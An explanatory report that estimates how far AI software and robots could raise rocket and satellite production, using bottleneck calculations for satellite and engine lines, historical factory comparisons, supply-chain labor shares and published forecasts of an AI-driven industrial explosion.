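The robots are getting better at unfamiliar situations. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that Figure's robots completed 56 percent of household tasks, including making beds and folding towels, in 30 homes they had never seen. Without training on Figure's data about human behavior, the robots completed only 9 percent. A factory is more predictable than a home, but a 44 percent failure rate would be far too high for flight hardware.

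The supply of robots may soon grow quickly. Tesla has started early production of its Optimus humanoid and plans to ship it to customers in 2027, initially for industrial work (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). Musk said the company had installed most of a line that could make a million robots a year, though reaching that rate would probably take a year or longer.

### AI in engineering and planning

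Software could save more labor than robots, because most people at these companies don't work on the hardware. If support labor makes up two-thirds of the hours, AI that halved it would save as much as robots that eliminated all touch labor, and the AI wouldn't need to handle physical parts.

To plan a machined part, for example, an engineer has to interpret the drawing, choose the cutting tools and the order of cuts, write the program and work out how to measure the result. Hadrian and CloudNC, which makes AI software for machine shops, are trying to automate this work. The software can catch many of its own mistakes by simulating the cuts before machining any metal. Lockheed Martin's test scripts are ordinary software, which AI now writes well, so smaller companies should find that approach easier to copy.

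The boldest claim is about electronics. According to Space Daily's *At a 140,000-square-foot plant in Long Beach that the aerospace industry calls* (2026), a California plant run by a former Raytheon executive uses AI agents to produce circuit boards for spacecraft and weapons in weeks instead of years. The plant's managers say they want to build more with a limited number of engineers, rather than replace them. Without a count of engineering hours, the labor saving can't be calculated from the shorter production time, because a board that used to take years must have spent most of that time waiting for parts, approvals or its turn on the line.

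AI could be especially useful for unplanned engineering, such as the satellite software that Raytheon didn't expect to finish on schedule in 2023. A contractor with today's AI tools might have been able to write it in time, but engineers would still have had to test it with the real hardware.

### What people still do by hand

Flexible cables are among the hardest things for robots to handle. Unlike a metal bracket, a cable bends differently each time a robot picks it up, and its far end can snag on something the robot can't see. The robot then has to line up the connector and push it fully into place without bending a pin. Fabric is similarly difficult because, according to Xinhua, too much force distorts it and too little fails to grip it.

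Even ordinary screws can be difficult for robots. Tan Dapeng, an engineering professor at Zhejiang University of Technology, told 潮新闻 that a robot must first align the threads, and that some nuts don't quite match their specification. An experienced mechanic feels when the fit is off and adjusts the angle. Powered tools and dedicated machines handle screws well when every part arrives in the same position, which is easier to arrange on a terminal line than inside a rocket.

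Tight access makes all of this worse. Technicians often work inside an engine bay or a nearly finished satellite, reaching around parts already installed. A robotic arm may not fit, and its own hand may block its cameras. Engineers can solve some of these problems by changing the design, for example so that workers can install cables before closing a panel. Such changes also help people, so they would be worth making even without robots.

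Rework is hard to automate because each defect is different. A robot can repeat a good weld thousands of times, but repairing a bad one requires finding out how deep the flaw goes, grinding out the right amount of metal and checking that the repair hasn't weakened the surrounding area. Low production makes this harder, since a factory that builds four engines a year produces few examples for a robot to learn from.

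Unusual faults require judgment as well as dexterity. 潮新闻 describes veteran workers who can tell what has gone wrong with a machine from its vibration or noise, knowledge that companies have rarely written down. The robots also add faults for people to fix. When a reporter visited a factory of the Chinese car brand Zeekr, its humanoid robots were missing because engineers had taken them back to the laboratory for adjustment.

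## How much faster could one factory run with AI and robots?

A typical rocket or satellite factory could probably make about four times as much in the same building if robots and AI did all the work. A cautious estimate is 1.3 times, and an optimistic one is 12 times. These figures are calculated from assumed values because nobody has built such a factory. They also depend on parts arriving on time, customers wanting the extra output, and robots being able to do every job, which today's robots can't.

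A factory can raise its output by running more hours, doing each step faster, or doing more work in parallel. The gain from longer hours is the easiest to calculate.

### Running day and night

A week has 168 hours, so a plant that now runs one shift, 40 hours a week, could run at most 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 times as long, and a plant that runs two shifts could run 2.1 times as long. Robots need repairs and maintenance. If they work 90 percent of the time, they run 151 hours a week, and the multiples fall to 3.8 and 1.9.

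Four or five crews of people could also keep a plant open all week without robots, if the company could find enough workers and was willing to pay them for nights and weekends.

Few space companies publish their shift patterns, so outsiders don't know how much more each factory could make by running longer hours. SpaceX's plants in Hawthorne and Redmond have so little floor space per employee that they probably run more than one shift already. Longer hours might therefore double their output but couldn't quadruple it.

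Some equipment, such as furnaces, 3D printers and vacuum chambers, won't gain anything from longer hours. It can run unattended, so well-run plants already run it overnight.

### The slowest step on a satellite line

A production line can't run faster than its slowest step:

throughput = lowest value, over all steps, of (stations × hours available per week ÷ hours per unit)

OneWeb's Florida plant is a good example because Tony Gingiss gave Aerospace America its station counts and the times for its main steps.

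Gingiss didn't say how many satellites fit in the chambers that heat and cool them. The table uses an assumed 15 places and a test of a week and a half, which is just enough for the plant's design rate of 10 satellites a week. The times for curing adhesive and for vibration testing are also assumptions. In the table, robots work at the same speed as people, but for 151 hours a week instead of 40.

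| Step | Stations | Hours per satellite | Satellites a week with people | Satellites a week with robots | Basis for the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each type of module | 2 | 8 | 10 | 38 | Reported |
| Final assembly | 2 | 8 | 10 | 38 | Reported |
| Adhesive curing | 2 | 24 | 14 | 14 | Assumed |
| Vibration test | 1 | 4 | 10 | 38 | Assumed |
| Heating and cooling | 15 | 252 | 10 | 10 | Middle of reported range |
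| Whole line | | | 10 | 10 | Calculated |

In this example, replacing every worker with a robot wouldn't raise output, because the chambers already run day and night and satellites would pile up in front of them. If OneWeb had built spare chambers, robots would raise output until those were full too.

The solution is to add chambers. To make 38 satellites a week, the plant would need about 57 chamber places instead of 15, and 6 curing places instead of 2. If each new chamber place took 200 square feet, including access, the 42 extra places would need 8,400 square feet. That is about 5 percent of the floor area of Amazon's satellite factory. Many plants could probably find that much room.

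### The slowest step on an engine line

Fewer production times have been published for engines. 3D Printing Industry reports that Rocket Lab can print all the main parts of its small Rutherford engine in one day, and that two other companies, LEAP 71 and HBD, needed 289 hours of continuous printing to make a larger experimental engine in one piece.

Suppose a plant makes about eight large engines a week, close to the rate SpaceX reportedly reached for Raptor in 2022. The table uses the 289-hour print, and all its other values are assumptions. People work in two shifts that together cover 80 hours a week, and the printers already run day and night.

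| Step | Stations | Hours per engine | Engines a week with people | Engines a week with robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing | 20 | 289 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Machining | 20 | 200 | 8.0 | 15.1 |
| Assembly | 8 | 80 | 8.0 | 15.1 |
| Test firing | 3 | 24 | 10.0 | 18.9 |
| Whole line | | | 8.0 | 10.4 |

Robots raise the plant's output by 30 percent before the printers become the bottleneck. With nine more printers, output would rise to 1.9 times its level without robots. The plant could achieve the same increase with its existing printers if printing took one day, as it does for the Rutherford engine.

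Making the assembly robots five times faster would then not increase output, because machining would still limit the line to about 15 engines a week. AI can plan better cuts and keep the machines busy, but heat and tool wear limit how fast they can remove metal.

Firing takes up very little of an engine's time on the test stand. NASASpaceflight (2025) reports a 354-second burn by a Raptor 3, about as long as any engine has to fire in flight. That is less than half a percent of the 24 hours each engine is assumed to spend on the stand. The rest goes to mounting, connecting, checking and removing the engine, and robots could speed up most of that work. If they did their part five times faster, the same three stands could test about 90 engines a week.

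Test stands have been a bottleneck before. According to Teslarati, the 28 engines for a single Falcon Heavy could almost exceed the capacity of SpaceX's three Merlin test stands at McGregor.

The site's current capacity is hard to work out from the number of firings. Alcantarilla Romera (2025), in *Raptor 3 testing ramps up at SpaceX McGregor*, counts 24 Raptor firings in one August week, but SpaceX fired one engine 13 times, so it tested at most 12 engines. NASASpaceflight describes a September week with only eight Raptor firings. One ended in an explosion, and SpaceX didn't use that stand again that week. Robots would lose that time too, unless they could repair the stand faster than people.

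### How much faster one unit could get through

The time one unit spends in production follows a different formula, called Amdahl's law after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If labor sets the pace for a share *p* of the time, and that part becomes *s* times faster, then:

cycle-time gain = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Suppose production takes 100 days and people set the pace for 80 of them. If robots do that part ten times faster, it takes 8 days. The other 20 days don't change, so the total falls to 28 days, making production about 3.6 times faster.

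For the OneWeb line, suppose that the modules take one day, final assembly another, vibration and final checks a third, and curing a fourth. With ten and a half days in the chamber, the total is 14.5 days. Labor sets the pace for only three of those days, so making labor ten times faster would cut the total to 11.8 days, and even instant labor would leave 11.5.

On the engine line, printing takes about 12 days. If machining takes 5 days, assembly 7 and testing 2, the total is 26 days. Labor limits the speed of assembly and testing, which together take 9 days, or 35 percent of the total.

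The RS-25 takes much longer to build, a little over four years. If its furnaces, machine tools and other equipment need six months of that, the rest goes to manual work or waiting for people, parts and decisions. AI could shorten much of that waiting. An engineer might take a week to decide whether a scratched part is safe to use, while a capable AI could check the drawings and past test results in minutes.

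| Case | Share of time paced by labor | Gain if labor is 10 times faster | Gain if labor takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OneWeb line | 21% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Engine line | 35% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Illustration | 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| RS-25, with six months of machine time | 87.5% | 4.7 | 8 |
| Illustration | 95% | 6.9 | 20 |

In these calculations, a slow test limits gains in cycle time much more than gains in throughput. With enough test chambers, the OneWeb line could make 3.8 times as many satellites, even though each one would still take more than 11 days.

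The company would need room for more satellites in the plant at once. By Little's law, making 10 satellites a week at 14.5 days each means having about 21 in the plant. With robots working day and night at human speed, each satellite would take about 12.5 days, and at 38 a week there would be about 68.

A shorter cycle time matters most where large, half-finished products fill the floor. The RS-25 plant needs 16 places to make four engines a year. If the engine's cycle time fell by a factor of 4.7, the same 16 places could produce about 19 a year.

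The same is true of rocket assembly buildings. SpaceX says its Gigabay in Texas will have 24 work cells for assembling and refurbishing Starships and their boosters. If that building alone had to assemble 1,000 ships a year, each ship would have to leave its cell in under nine days, even if no cells were used for boosters or repairs. Crews currently need a few weeks just to stack part of a booster.

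Binder (2026) is more optimistic about leftover human work, arguing in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before the economy needed more workers, because those freed from the other 19 could take on the remaining one. This is plausible for a whole economy over several years. But in a single factory, a former welder can't immediately certify flight software, and the chambers or machine tools would probably limit output long before it had grown 20-fold.

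### A robot that made one step 33 times faster

Rocket Lab sped up a single step in making its small Electron rocket by installing a large robot, nicknamed Rosie, to mark, cut, drill and sand the carbon-fiber structures. According to *Rocket Lab's 'Rosie' the Robot Can Build a Booster*, this work had taken more than 400 hours, and the robot did it in 12.

At the time, the company was making one rocket every 30 days and wanted to build and launch one every 7 days, according to SpaceNews. By July 2021, it was advertising one every 20 days, quoted in SlashGear's *Rocket Lab Turns Out A New Rocket Every 20 Days Using Robotics*. The robot made its step at least 33 times faster, while the production rate rose by a factor of 1.5.

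Other steps must have limited the line, or Rocket Lab didn't need more rockets. It's unclear whether the 400 hours measured labor or elapsed time. Either way, the figure for one machine is a poor guide to the output of the whole factory.

### Changing the product, the tests and the floor

A company with capable robots could redesign its product to suit them. Binder points out that factories need nimble hands today because engineers designed the work for people. A robot doesn't need to grip a screwdriver if the tool is built into its arm. Engineers could also replace flexible cables with rigid connectors.

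Some automation doesn't need robots. Cameras already do most of the visual inspection at OneWeb's module stations. They compare each module with a computer model, and the technician can't continue until any fault is fixed. Gingiss put the automated share of inspection at around 95%, even though people did most of the assembly.

Shorter tests could help even more. If the OneWeb line's chamber test took 3 days instead of 10.5, the cycle time would drop from 14.5 days to 7 without any robots, and the same 15 test places could handle 35 satellites a week. Labor would then set the pace for 43 percent of the cycle time instead of 21 percent, and making that labor ten times faster would cut the cycle from 7 days to 4.3.

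Amazon already uses liquid nitrogen to cool its test chambers quickly, and robotic arms to help test and calibrate communications equipment, the company says. Standards may also be less of an obstacle than before. The European body that writes standards for space projects revised its testing standard to make clear that it doesn't cover satellite constellations (ECSS, 2022). Constellation makers therefore have more freedom to choose their tests, unless a customer insists on the ones in the standard.

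A factory could also fit more work onto the same floor. MDA Space's *Manufacturing Now Underway at New High-Volume Satellite Facility* describes a 185,000-square-foot expansion in Montréal designed for up to two satellites a day. Factories of similar size in Washington state make far more:

| Plant | Square feet | Satellites a week | Weekly satellites per 100,000 square feet (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
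| SpaceX, Redmond | 165,530 | About 70, achieved | 42 |
| Amazon, Kirkland | 172,000 | 30, stated capacity | 17 |
| MDA Space, Montréal | 185,000 | 10 to 14, stated capacity | 5 to 8 |

The satellites differ in size and complexity, and SpaceX makes some parts elsewhere, so the comparison is rough. Still, plants run by people differ by a factor of five or more. Robots could work in tighter aisles and on stacked platforms, and they don't need break rooms or desks. But a humanoid robot takes up about as much space as a person, so the savings would depend on using other kinds of machines.

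### Car plants

Car factories show how productive people and conventional robots can be when the design is stable and demand is huge. In 2005, the most efficient assembly plant in North America, Ford's in Atlanta, needed 15.37 hours of labor per vehicle, according to Assembly Magazine.

A broader count, which includes office staff but not workers at separate parts companies, gives a higher figure. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hours Worked for Manufacturing* (2026) records 603.6 million hours of work in motor vehicle manufacturing in 2025, or about 60 hours per vehicle if the industry built about 10 million.

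BCG (2026) reports that European plants made an average of 150,000 vehicles each in 2025. That is about 41 an hour if a plant runs two eight-hour shifts 230 days a year. BMW's target for its humanoid robots is one car every 84 seconds, or about 43 an hour.

A car that takes 60 hours of labor and weighs an assumed 1,800 kilograms needs about 0.03 hours per kilogram. A Starlink satellite takes one to two hours per kilogram, or 30 to 60 times as much. Automation couldn't necessarily cut the satellite's hours by that factor, because SpaceX makes many of its own parts, while the car figure leaves out most suppliers' labor. A satellite also has far more electronics per kilogram and has to work in a vacuum without repairs.

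The average European car plant makes about 40 times as many units a year as Redmond does, but in a much larger building. If it covers 3 million square feet, it makes only 2.3 times as many units per square foot, or about 7 times as much by weight. This suggests that Redmond could make several times as much in the same space, but probably not 40 times.

### Bombers at Willow Run

Ford's Willow Run plant in Michigan is the best-known case of a company applying car-factory methods to aircraft. In April 1944, it built 453 B-24 bombers in 468 working hours, or about one an hour, according to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*.

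MiGFlug's *When America Built a Bomber Every Hour*, an article on a company blog, says the plant ran around the clock and built 428 bombers that month. That works out to one bomber every 101 minutes, but the article also claims one every 63 minutes. The Henry Ford's figures are much more consistent. They describe two nine-hour shifts, six days a week, so even Willow Run could have operated for 1.6 times as many hours by running around the clock.

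Parallel lines can feed a faster final line. The Henry Ford's *Flow Chart for B-24 Production at the Willow Run Bomber Plant, 1944* describes four assembly lines that merged into two and then one. To feed a final line that finished a bomber every hour, each of the first four lines had to complete its work on a bomber only about every four hours.

The plant employed more than 15,000 women at its peak, about 35 percent of the staff, so the total was about 43,000. If all of them worked one nine-hour shift on each of 26 days that April, each bomber took about 22,000 hours of labor. This figure is approximate because employment may have peaked in another month and some of the staff made kits of parts for other factories.

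Boeing increased its output 3.6-fold with hardly any more direct workers, which is probably a better guide to what reorganizing an existing factory can achieve than a comparison of Willow Run with other B-24 plants. Assembly Magazine reports that those plants could build only one bomber a day even under the best conditions, which would make Willow Run's methods look about 17 times as productive. One a day is a poor baseline, because Boeing's Seattle plant was delivering about 13 B-17s per working day by March 1944.

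Willow Run also had trouble because the government kept modifying the B-24, and each change required slow, expensive work on the line. The plant didn't reach full speed until 1944, two years after its early difficulties brought a Senate investigator to the site. Robots that AI could quickly reprogram would make such changes cheaper, although workers or robots would still have to replace the molds and fixtures.

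Modern aerospace products are harder to build and are made in much smaller numbers. The three F-35 fighter plants produced 191 aircraft in 2025, or one every 46 hours, according to MiGFlug. This is slower than Willow Run partly because each aircraft takes more work, but also because governments order far fewer of them. Willow Run reached its speed with a frozen design, tens of thousands of workers and thousands of orders, and no space factory currently has all of these.

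### Estimates for a single factory

The estimates below combine longer hours, faster work and extra workstations. They also allow for equipment such as printers and chambers, whose pace doesn't depend on labor.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours the plant runs now, per week | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Hours it would run with robots | 151 | 151 | 160 |
| Gain from longer hours | 1.9 | 2.5 | 4 |
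| Speed of robots compared with people | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Gain from more workstations in the building | None | None | 1.5 |
| Gain in labor-paced steps | 1.5 | 3.8 | 12 |
| Limit set by printers, furnaces and chambers | 1.3 | None, after adding more | None, after adding more and shortening tests |
| Automation headroom | 1.3 | 3.8 | 12 |

The low estimate is for a plant that replaces its workers with robots. The robots are a little slower than people, and the company buys no other equipment, so the plant soon reaches the same kind of limit as the engine line.

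In the middle estimate, the company keeps the same product but adds enough printers, furnaces and test chambers to keep up with the robots. The robots work 50 percent faster than people, which is a guess about future machines. If they matched human speed, the headroom would be 2.5. The number of shifts the plant runs now matters just as much. With robots 50 percent faster than people, the headroom would be 5.7 for a plant that now runs one shift and 2.8 for one that runs two.

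The high estimate requires nearly everything to go well. The plant must start from a single shift, fit 50 percent more workstations into the building, and redesign its product and tests so that no other step holds up the robots. This estimate is far-fetched for a plant as busy as Redmond, which would have to turn out about 1.7 times as much weight per square foot as the car plant. Redmond's headroom more likely falls between the low and middle estimates, because the plant probably runs more than one shift and already uses its floor space more intensively than its rivals.

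## What would limit a whole industry with abundant machine labor?

If robots and AI did the work at every supplier as well as at the final factory, a shortage of workers would no longer limit rocket and satellite production. Specialized equipment, the time needed to build new plants, and launches would probably become the main constraints. How fast the industry could keep growing is much less certain. Published forecasts for whole economies range from a doubling every few months to barely any acceleration by 2075, mostly because of different assumptions about how soon machines can do the last human tasks.

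The estimate that a single factory could make about four times as much assumed that its parts would arrive on time. If every satellite plant quadrupled its output, suppliers would have to expand too.

### From ore to satellites and engines

A satellite's aluminum frame starts as bauxite. Refineries turn the ore into aluminum oxide, smelters use a lot of electricity to extract the metal, and mills and machine shops shape it. Most solar cells and computer chips start as purified silicon, which manufacturers form into crystals and slice into wafers. Turning a wafer into solar cells takes relatively few steps, while making advanced chips from one takes hundreds and requires equipment that only a handful of companies can make.

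An engine needs more metalworking. Alloy makers melt nickel, copper and other metals to exact recipes, foundries and forges turn the alloys into rough parts, and machine tools cut those parts to shape. Machine tools also contain precision castings, bearings and electronics, so a company that wants many more engines may have to wait for more machine tools.

Raw materials are unlikely to run short, because the space industry uses so little of them. Smelting a tonne of aluminum takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder's series on how fast an automated economy could grow. Even if a 575-kilogram Starlink satellite were solid aluminum, smelting the metal for 70 a week would take an average of 3.6 megawatts, compared with the roughly 1,000 megawatts SpaceX gives as the capacity of its COLOSSUS data centers.

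The same is true of rockets. If SpaceX built 1,000 complete Starships a year, each with an assumed 300 tonnes of steel, it would use about 0.02 percent of the iron ore the world mines. If each Starship had 39 engines containing a tonne of nickel apiece, the engines would take about 1 percent of world nickel production. Shortages are more likely in the middle of the supply chain, where a few plants make castings, chips or laser terminals to demanding specifications.

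### How much of the price is labor?

Input-output tables record what each industry buys from every other, so economists can use them to follow a product's cost back through its suppliers. In matrix form, the total labor in a dollar of each product is:

total labor = *l* × (*I* − *A*)⁻¹

The list *l* gives each industry's spending on its own workers per dollar of output, the table *A* gives its purchases from every other industry, and *I* is the identity matrix. The inverse adds up every round of purchases.

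No published table isolates rockets or satellites. The earlier estimate that labor makes up about half of the price used 2023 figures for US private space industries, which paid about 30 cents of each dollar of output to their own workers and 44 cents to suppliers. If every supplier divided its revenue the same way, the labor would be spread along the chain like this:

| Who does the work | Share of final price (calculated) |
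|---|---|
| Final producer | 30.1% |
| Its direct suppliers | 13.4% |
| Their suppliers | 5.9% |
| The next tier | 2.6% |
| Everyone further upstream | 2.1% |
| Total | 54% |

Suppliers differ in how much labor they use. If labor made up 40 to 65 percent of the price of purchased parts, counting the whole supply chain behind them, labor's total share would be 48 to 59 percent. Some of the remaining money replaces worn-out machines and buildings, which also took labor to make. If wear accounts for 15 percent of the price and half of that is labor, the total rises by another 7 or 8 points. A fair range for labor's total share is therefore 50 to 65 percent.

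A labor share of 54 percent implies about 3,500 to 7,000 hours of work for a $1 million OneWeb satellite, at the hourly costs used earlier, in 2019 dollars. This overlaps with the earlier estimate of 5,000 to 11,000 hours, which was based on suppliers' revenue per employee. For a Raptor engine quoted at $2 million to $2.5 million, the same share implies 5,400 to 13,500 hours, including suppliers' work. Both labor-share estimates could be low because the hourly costs include overhead that the labor share leaves out.

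If labor were free throughout the supply chain and nothing else changed, the cost of a satellite or engine would therefore fall by half to two-thirds. Automating only the final producer would cut it by about 30 percent. Buyers might not get the whole saving. If chip plants couldn't keep up with demand, for example, chip makers could raise prices and keep much of it.

### Equipment, buildings and power

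Automation would both help and strain suppliers. A foundry that can't find enough metalworkers could use robots, which would remove one of today's possible bottlenecks. But once all its customers' factories run faster, the foundry has to produce several times as much, and its furnaces may already run day and night.

Industry could relieve a shortage of furnaces and machine tools by making more of them, and could do so surprisingly quickly if labor were abundant. Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how long each industry's equipment would take to produce enough to replace itself and everything its suppliers use. With robots working around the clock, machine tools would take 29 days, iron and steel 18 days, and electric power 30 days, or 19 months if the power came from solar panels.

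The whole economy couldn't double in a month, because every industry also has to supply the others. Binder finds that it could double in about seven months with today's energy sources and 17 with solar power. The figures for individual industries are averages, so they may not reflect a long wait for one rare machine. According to Part 1, standard machinery arrives within weeks, while some specialized equipment takes over a year.

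Robots could be scarce at first. *How fast could robot production scale up*, by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, says production can't grow much faster than current trends until new factories open. It estimates that a shortage of precision reducers, the gears that let a robot's joints move slowly and accurately, would cap humanoid production at about 500,000 a year, around 30 times output at the time.

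Space companies would need only a small part of that supply. A robot working at human speed for 151 hours a week could do the work of almost four people. Fewer than 6,000 robots could match the hours of SpaceX's entire staff, even if every job there were physical. Suppliers would need many more, and so would companies in every other industry.

A shortage of workers partly limits the power supply today. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that the US doesn't have enough electricians, line workers and other tradespeople for the data center boom. Robots that could wire buildings and repair power lines would ease that shortage, but utilities would still need transformers, land and permission to build.

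Permits and launches could limit the space industry long before ore or electricity does. If SpaceX's Redmond plant quadrupled its output to 280 satellites a week and a Starship could carry 60 of them, launching them all would take about 240 flights a year, nearly ten times the 25 that SpaceX is currently allowed from its Texas site. Robots could build launch pads and propellant plants, but regulators would still have to decide how much noise and air traffic disruption to accept.

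### A jump in output and a faster growth rate

Automating existing factories raises output only once. If satellite makers installed robots in all their factories over a year and output rose fivefold, that would be about 2.3 doublings (log₂ 5). After they converted the last factory, growth would fall back to the rate at which companies add new plants and equipment.

The table compares that industry with one that has no sudden jump but doubles every year by building new capacity. Both start at 1, and the first industry grows at 10 percent a year after its jump.

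| Year | Fivefold rise, then 10% a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 6.1 | 8 |
| 5 | 7.3 | 32 |
| 10 | 11.8 | 1,024 |

The industry that doubles every year overtakes the other in year 3. By year 10 it would be making about a thousand times as many satellites as at the start, but it would probably run out of customers well before then.

To turn a jump in output into sustained growth, robots also have to speed up factory construction. OneWeb's Florida plant opened in July 2019, about 28 months after the company broke ground. SpaceX's Bastrop factory took less than two years to reach high-volume production. An industry that doubled its number of plants in each 28-month round of construction would double its output every 28 months.

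Some companies can already build much faster than usual. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, according to Binder, although most factories take one to two years. SpaceX switched on the first part of COLOSSUS in 122 days and the first part of COLOSSUS II in 91, compared with about two years for a typical new 100-megawatt data center. SpaceX saved time by converting existing industrial sites, and a data center is simpler to equip than a satellite factory. Still, human workers achieved these times, so much of the usual delay must come from planning, financing and waiting rather than from a lack of robots.

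Slow construction reduces growth less than one might expect. In Binder's model, builders pay for materials gradually, so the relevant delay is about half the construction time. A building that takes a year ties up its materials for six months on average. With robots and round-the-clock production, that delay lengthens the economy's doubling time from about 10 or 11 months to 12. If construction takes four years, the average delay is two years and the doubling time is 17 months.

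### Forecasts of an industrial explosion

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought describe three stages of industrial growth. AI first directs human workers, which they argue could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and the factories and robots together can reproduce themselves about once a year. In the last stage, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks, though nobody has built such machines.

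Binder reaches a similar result for the robot stage with much more detailed data. Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses tables for 398 US industries and records of the equipment and buildings each one needs. Binder assumes that machines do all the work, that production methods otherwise stay the same, and that the economy reinvests everything it makes. Binder then calculates the fastest rate at which the economy's equipment can reproduce itself. Each row below adds another cost or delay to the rows above it.

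| Assumption added | Doubling time at wartime intensity | Doubling time with every plant running 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 10 months | 6 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 11 months | 7 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 12 months | 7 months |
| Construction and delivery delays | 14 months | 9 months |
| Some output goes to consumption | 26 months | 15 months |

"Wartime intensity" means plants run day and night but still stop for maintenance. Binder expects the figures for an automated economy to fall between those in the two columns.

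Labor is cheap in this model because a humanoid costs $30,000 and does about $260,000 of work a year. Binder writes in a shorter article that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips wouldn't significantly affect growth. But in the series itself, the same increase would lengthen the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1 if plants ran as they do now.

Turning to poorer metal deposits would barely slow the whole economy's growth, even though copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need two to three times as much mining equipment per tonne. Oil would be a bigger problem, because building enough equipment for an economy four times as large would nearly exhaust the reserves. Burning coal instead would do enormous damage to the climate. With solar or nuclear power, Binder's doubling time at wartime intensity is about a year and a half, excluding construction delays.

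The first doubling would also be slower, because today's economy makes too few of the things that growth requires. Machinery is 1.1 percent of US output now and would be 17 percent in the fastest-growing version of the economy. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the transition to that economy. If the economy invested half its output and new equipment took six months to come into use, energy production would take 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 to double again, but machinery and metal production could double within months. Since satellites and rockets take little energy to make, their production could probably grow faster than the economy as a whole if their makers could outbid other buyers for machine tools.

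Better methods might speed up growth further. Part 3 estimates a doubling time of four to eight months if companies change how they build and operate factories to suit cheap robot labor. Part 4 designs solar power systems that could reproduce themselves in weeks. These systems depend on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale, and Binder accepts that chips, robots and vehicles might hold back the rest of the economy. Satellites need advanced chips, so the shortest doubling times are probably a poor guide to how fast satellite production could grow.

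Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models how investment in computing lets AI do more tasks, which raises output and pays for more computing. In the model, annual growth rises from its recent average of about 3 percent to roughly 6 to 60 percent, or 2 to 20 times that average. The model's technical paper, also called *GATE* (2025), includes extra costs for expanding equipment quickly and an optional fixed resource, such as land.

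GATE is less useful than Binder's work for estimating factory output, because it assumes that AI can replace workers in any task without a robot. Its default forecasts also show rapid growth starting much too early. Potlogea and Ho (2025) point out in *AI and explosive growth redux* that it predicts growth of 23 percent in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. They recommend using the model to understand what drives growth, not to predict when it will happen.

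### The weak-link objection

Many economists expect far slower growth, because they think a few tasks that machines can't do will hold back all the others. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls these tasks "weak links." Its model uses an elasticity of substitution well below one, which means producers can't easily make up for a shortage of one input by using more of another. For example, a satellite company can't replace a missing flight computer with extra solar panels, however cheap the panels are.

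A simple case shows how strong the effect can be. If the elasticity is one-half and workers stay in their current tasks, the formula becomes:

output = 1 ÷ (sum over all tasks of share ÷ speed)

This limit has the same form as Amdahl's law. If machines did 90 percent of the tasks instantly, output would rise tenfold, and at 99 percent it would rise a hundredfold. Most of the gain therefore comes from automating the last few tasks. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) argues that growth can't speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

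Jones and Tonetti base their forecasts on how automation has spread through the US economy since 1950. If AI continues that pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If the whole economy instead starts to improve as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes in the model rise without limit around 2060. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor's blog post about the paper, reports that the paper's fastest scenario reaches 13 percent growth by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then, because automation could come sooner than Jones considers.

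Critics also question whether the past is a good guide. Coey (2026, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*) argues that companies would direct research at whatever was holding them back, whereas Jones and Tonetti's model spreads new ideas across all tasks. The main limit on growth in that model is the slow growth of human labor, and Coey suggests treating AI as a new kind of worker that companies can build in unlimited numbers. But Coey admits that proposing these changes is much easier than modeling them.

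Potlogea and Ho tested the objection in GATE, which also treats tasks as hard to substitute for one another, with a default elasticity that works out to about 0.6. They added frictions that discourage investment and prevented displaced workers from moving to other tasks. The model still predicted 12 percent growth once AI could do 40 percent of tasks, so it reaches fast growth even with fairly strong bottlenecks. This suggests the two sides disagree less about whether bottlenecks exist than about how fast machines will spread to new tasks.

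Binder replies that many weak links have nothing to do with making things. An automated industry can build machines even if people still want human babysitters and singers. This is a good answer for physical output, which is what matters for rockets and satellites, but it doesn't work for tasks inside the supply chain, such as certifying a casting, approving a launch or aligning the optics of a laser terminal. If any of these stayed slow and nobody found a way around it, cheap labor elsewhere would mostly produce stockpiles waiting for that step.

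The input-output tables can't settle this, because they group thousands of different products into each industry and treat every product in a group as interchangeable. Binder's doubling times hold only if machines can do every necessary task, so they are best read as estimates of the growth that equipment could support after full automation. In Jones and Tonetti's slower case, automation stays partial for decades, and today's robots are still much closer to that case.

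### SpaceX's plans for chips and the Moon

SpaceX is trying to remove one bottleneck by making its own chips. *SpaceX and Tesla choose Texas for AI chip manufacturing plant* (Stimson, 2026) reports that the two companies plan a 100-million-square-foot plant called Terafab. It would supply chips for Tesla's cars and Optimus robots, as well as for data centers in space.

In December 2026, *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* (Graves, 2026) reported that SpaceX had filed permits for the site. The first phase is an investment of more than $16.8 billion and should create 3,000 jobs. That is $5.6 million per job, about four times the figure for Amazon's new satellite sites. A chip plant needs so much equipment per worker that replacing the workers with robots would do little to reduce the cost of building another plant.

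Elon Musk has also proposed factories on the Moon that would make satellites from local materials and launch them with an electromagnetic track. SpaceX hasn't built any part of such a factory. A lunar factory could reduce the need for launches from Earth, since the Moon has weaker gravity and no atmosphere to slow a satellite down. But SpaceX would first have to send mining equipment, smelters, machine tools and a power plant, and it would probably have to keep sending chips until someone built a chip plant there.
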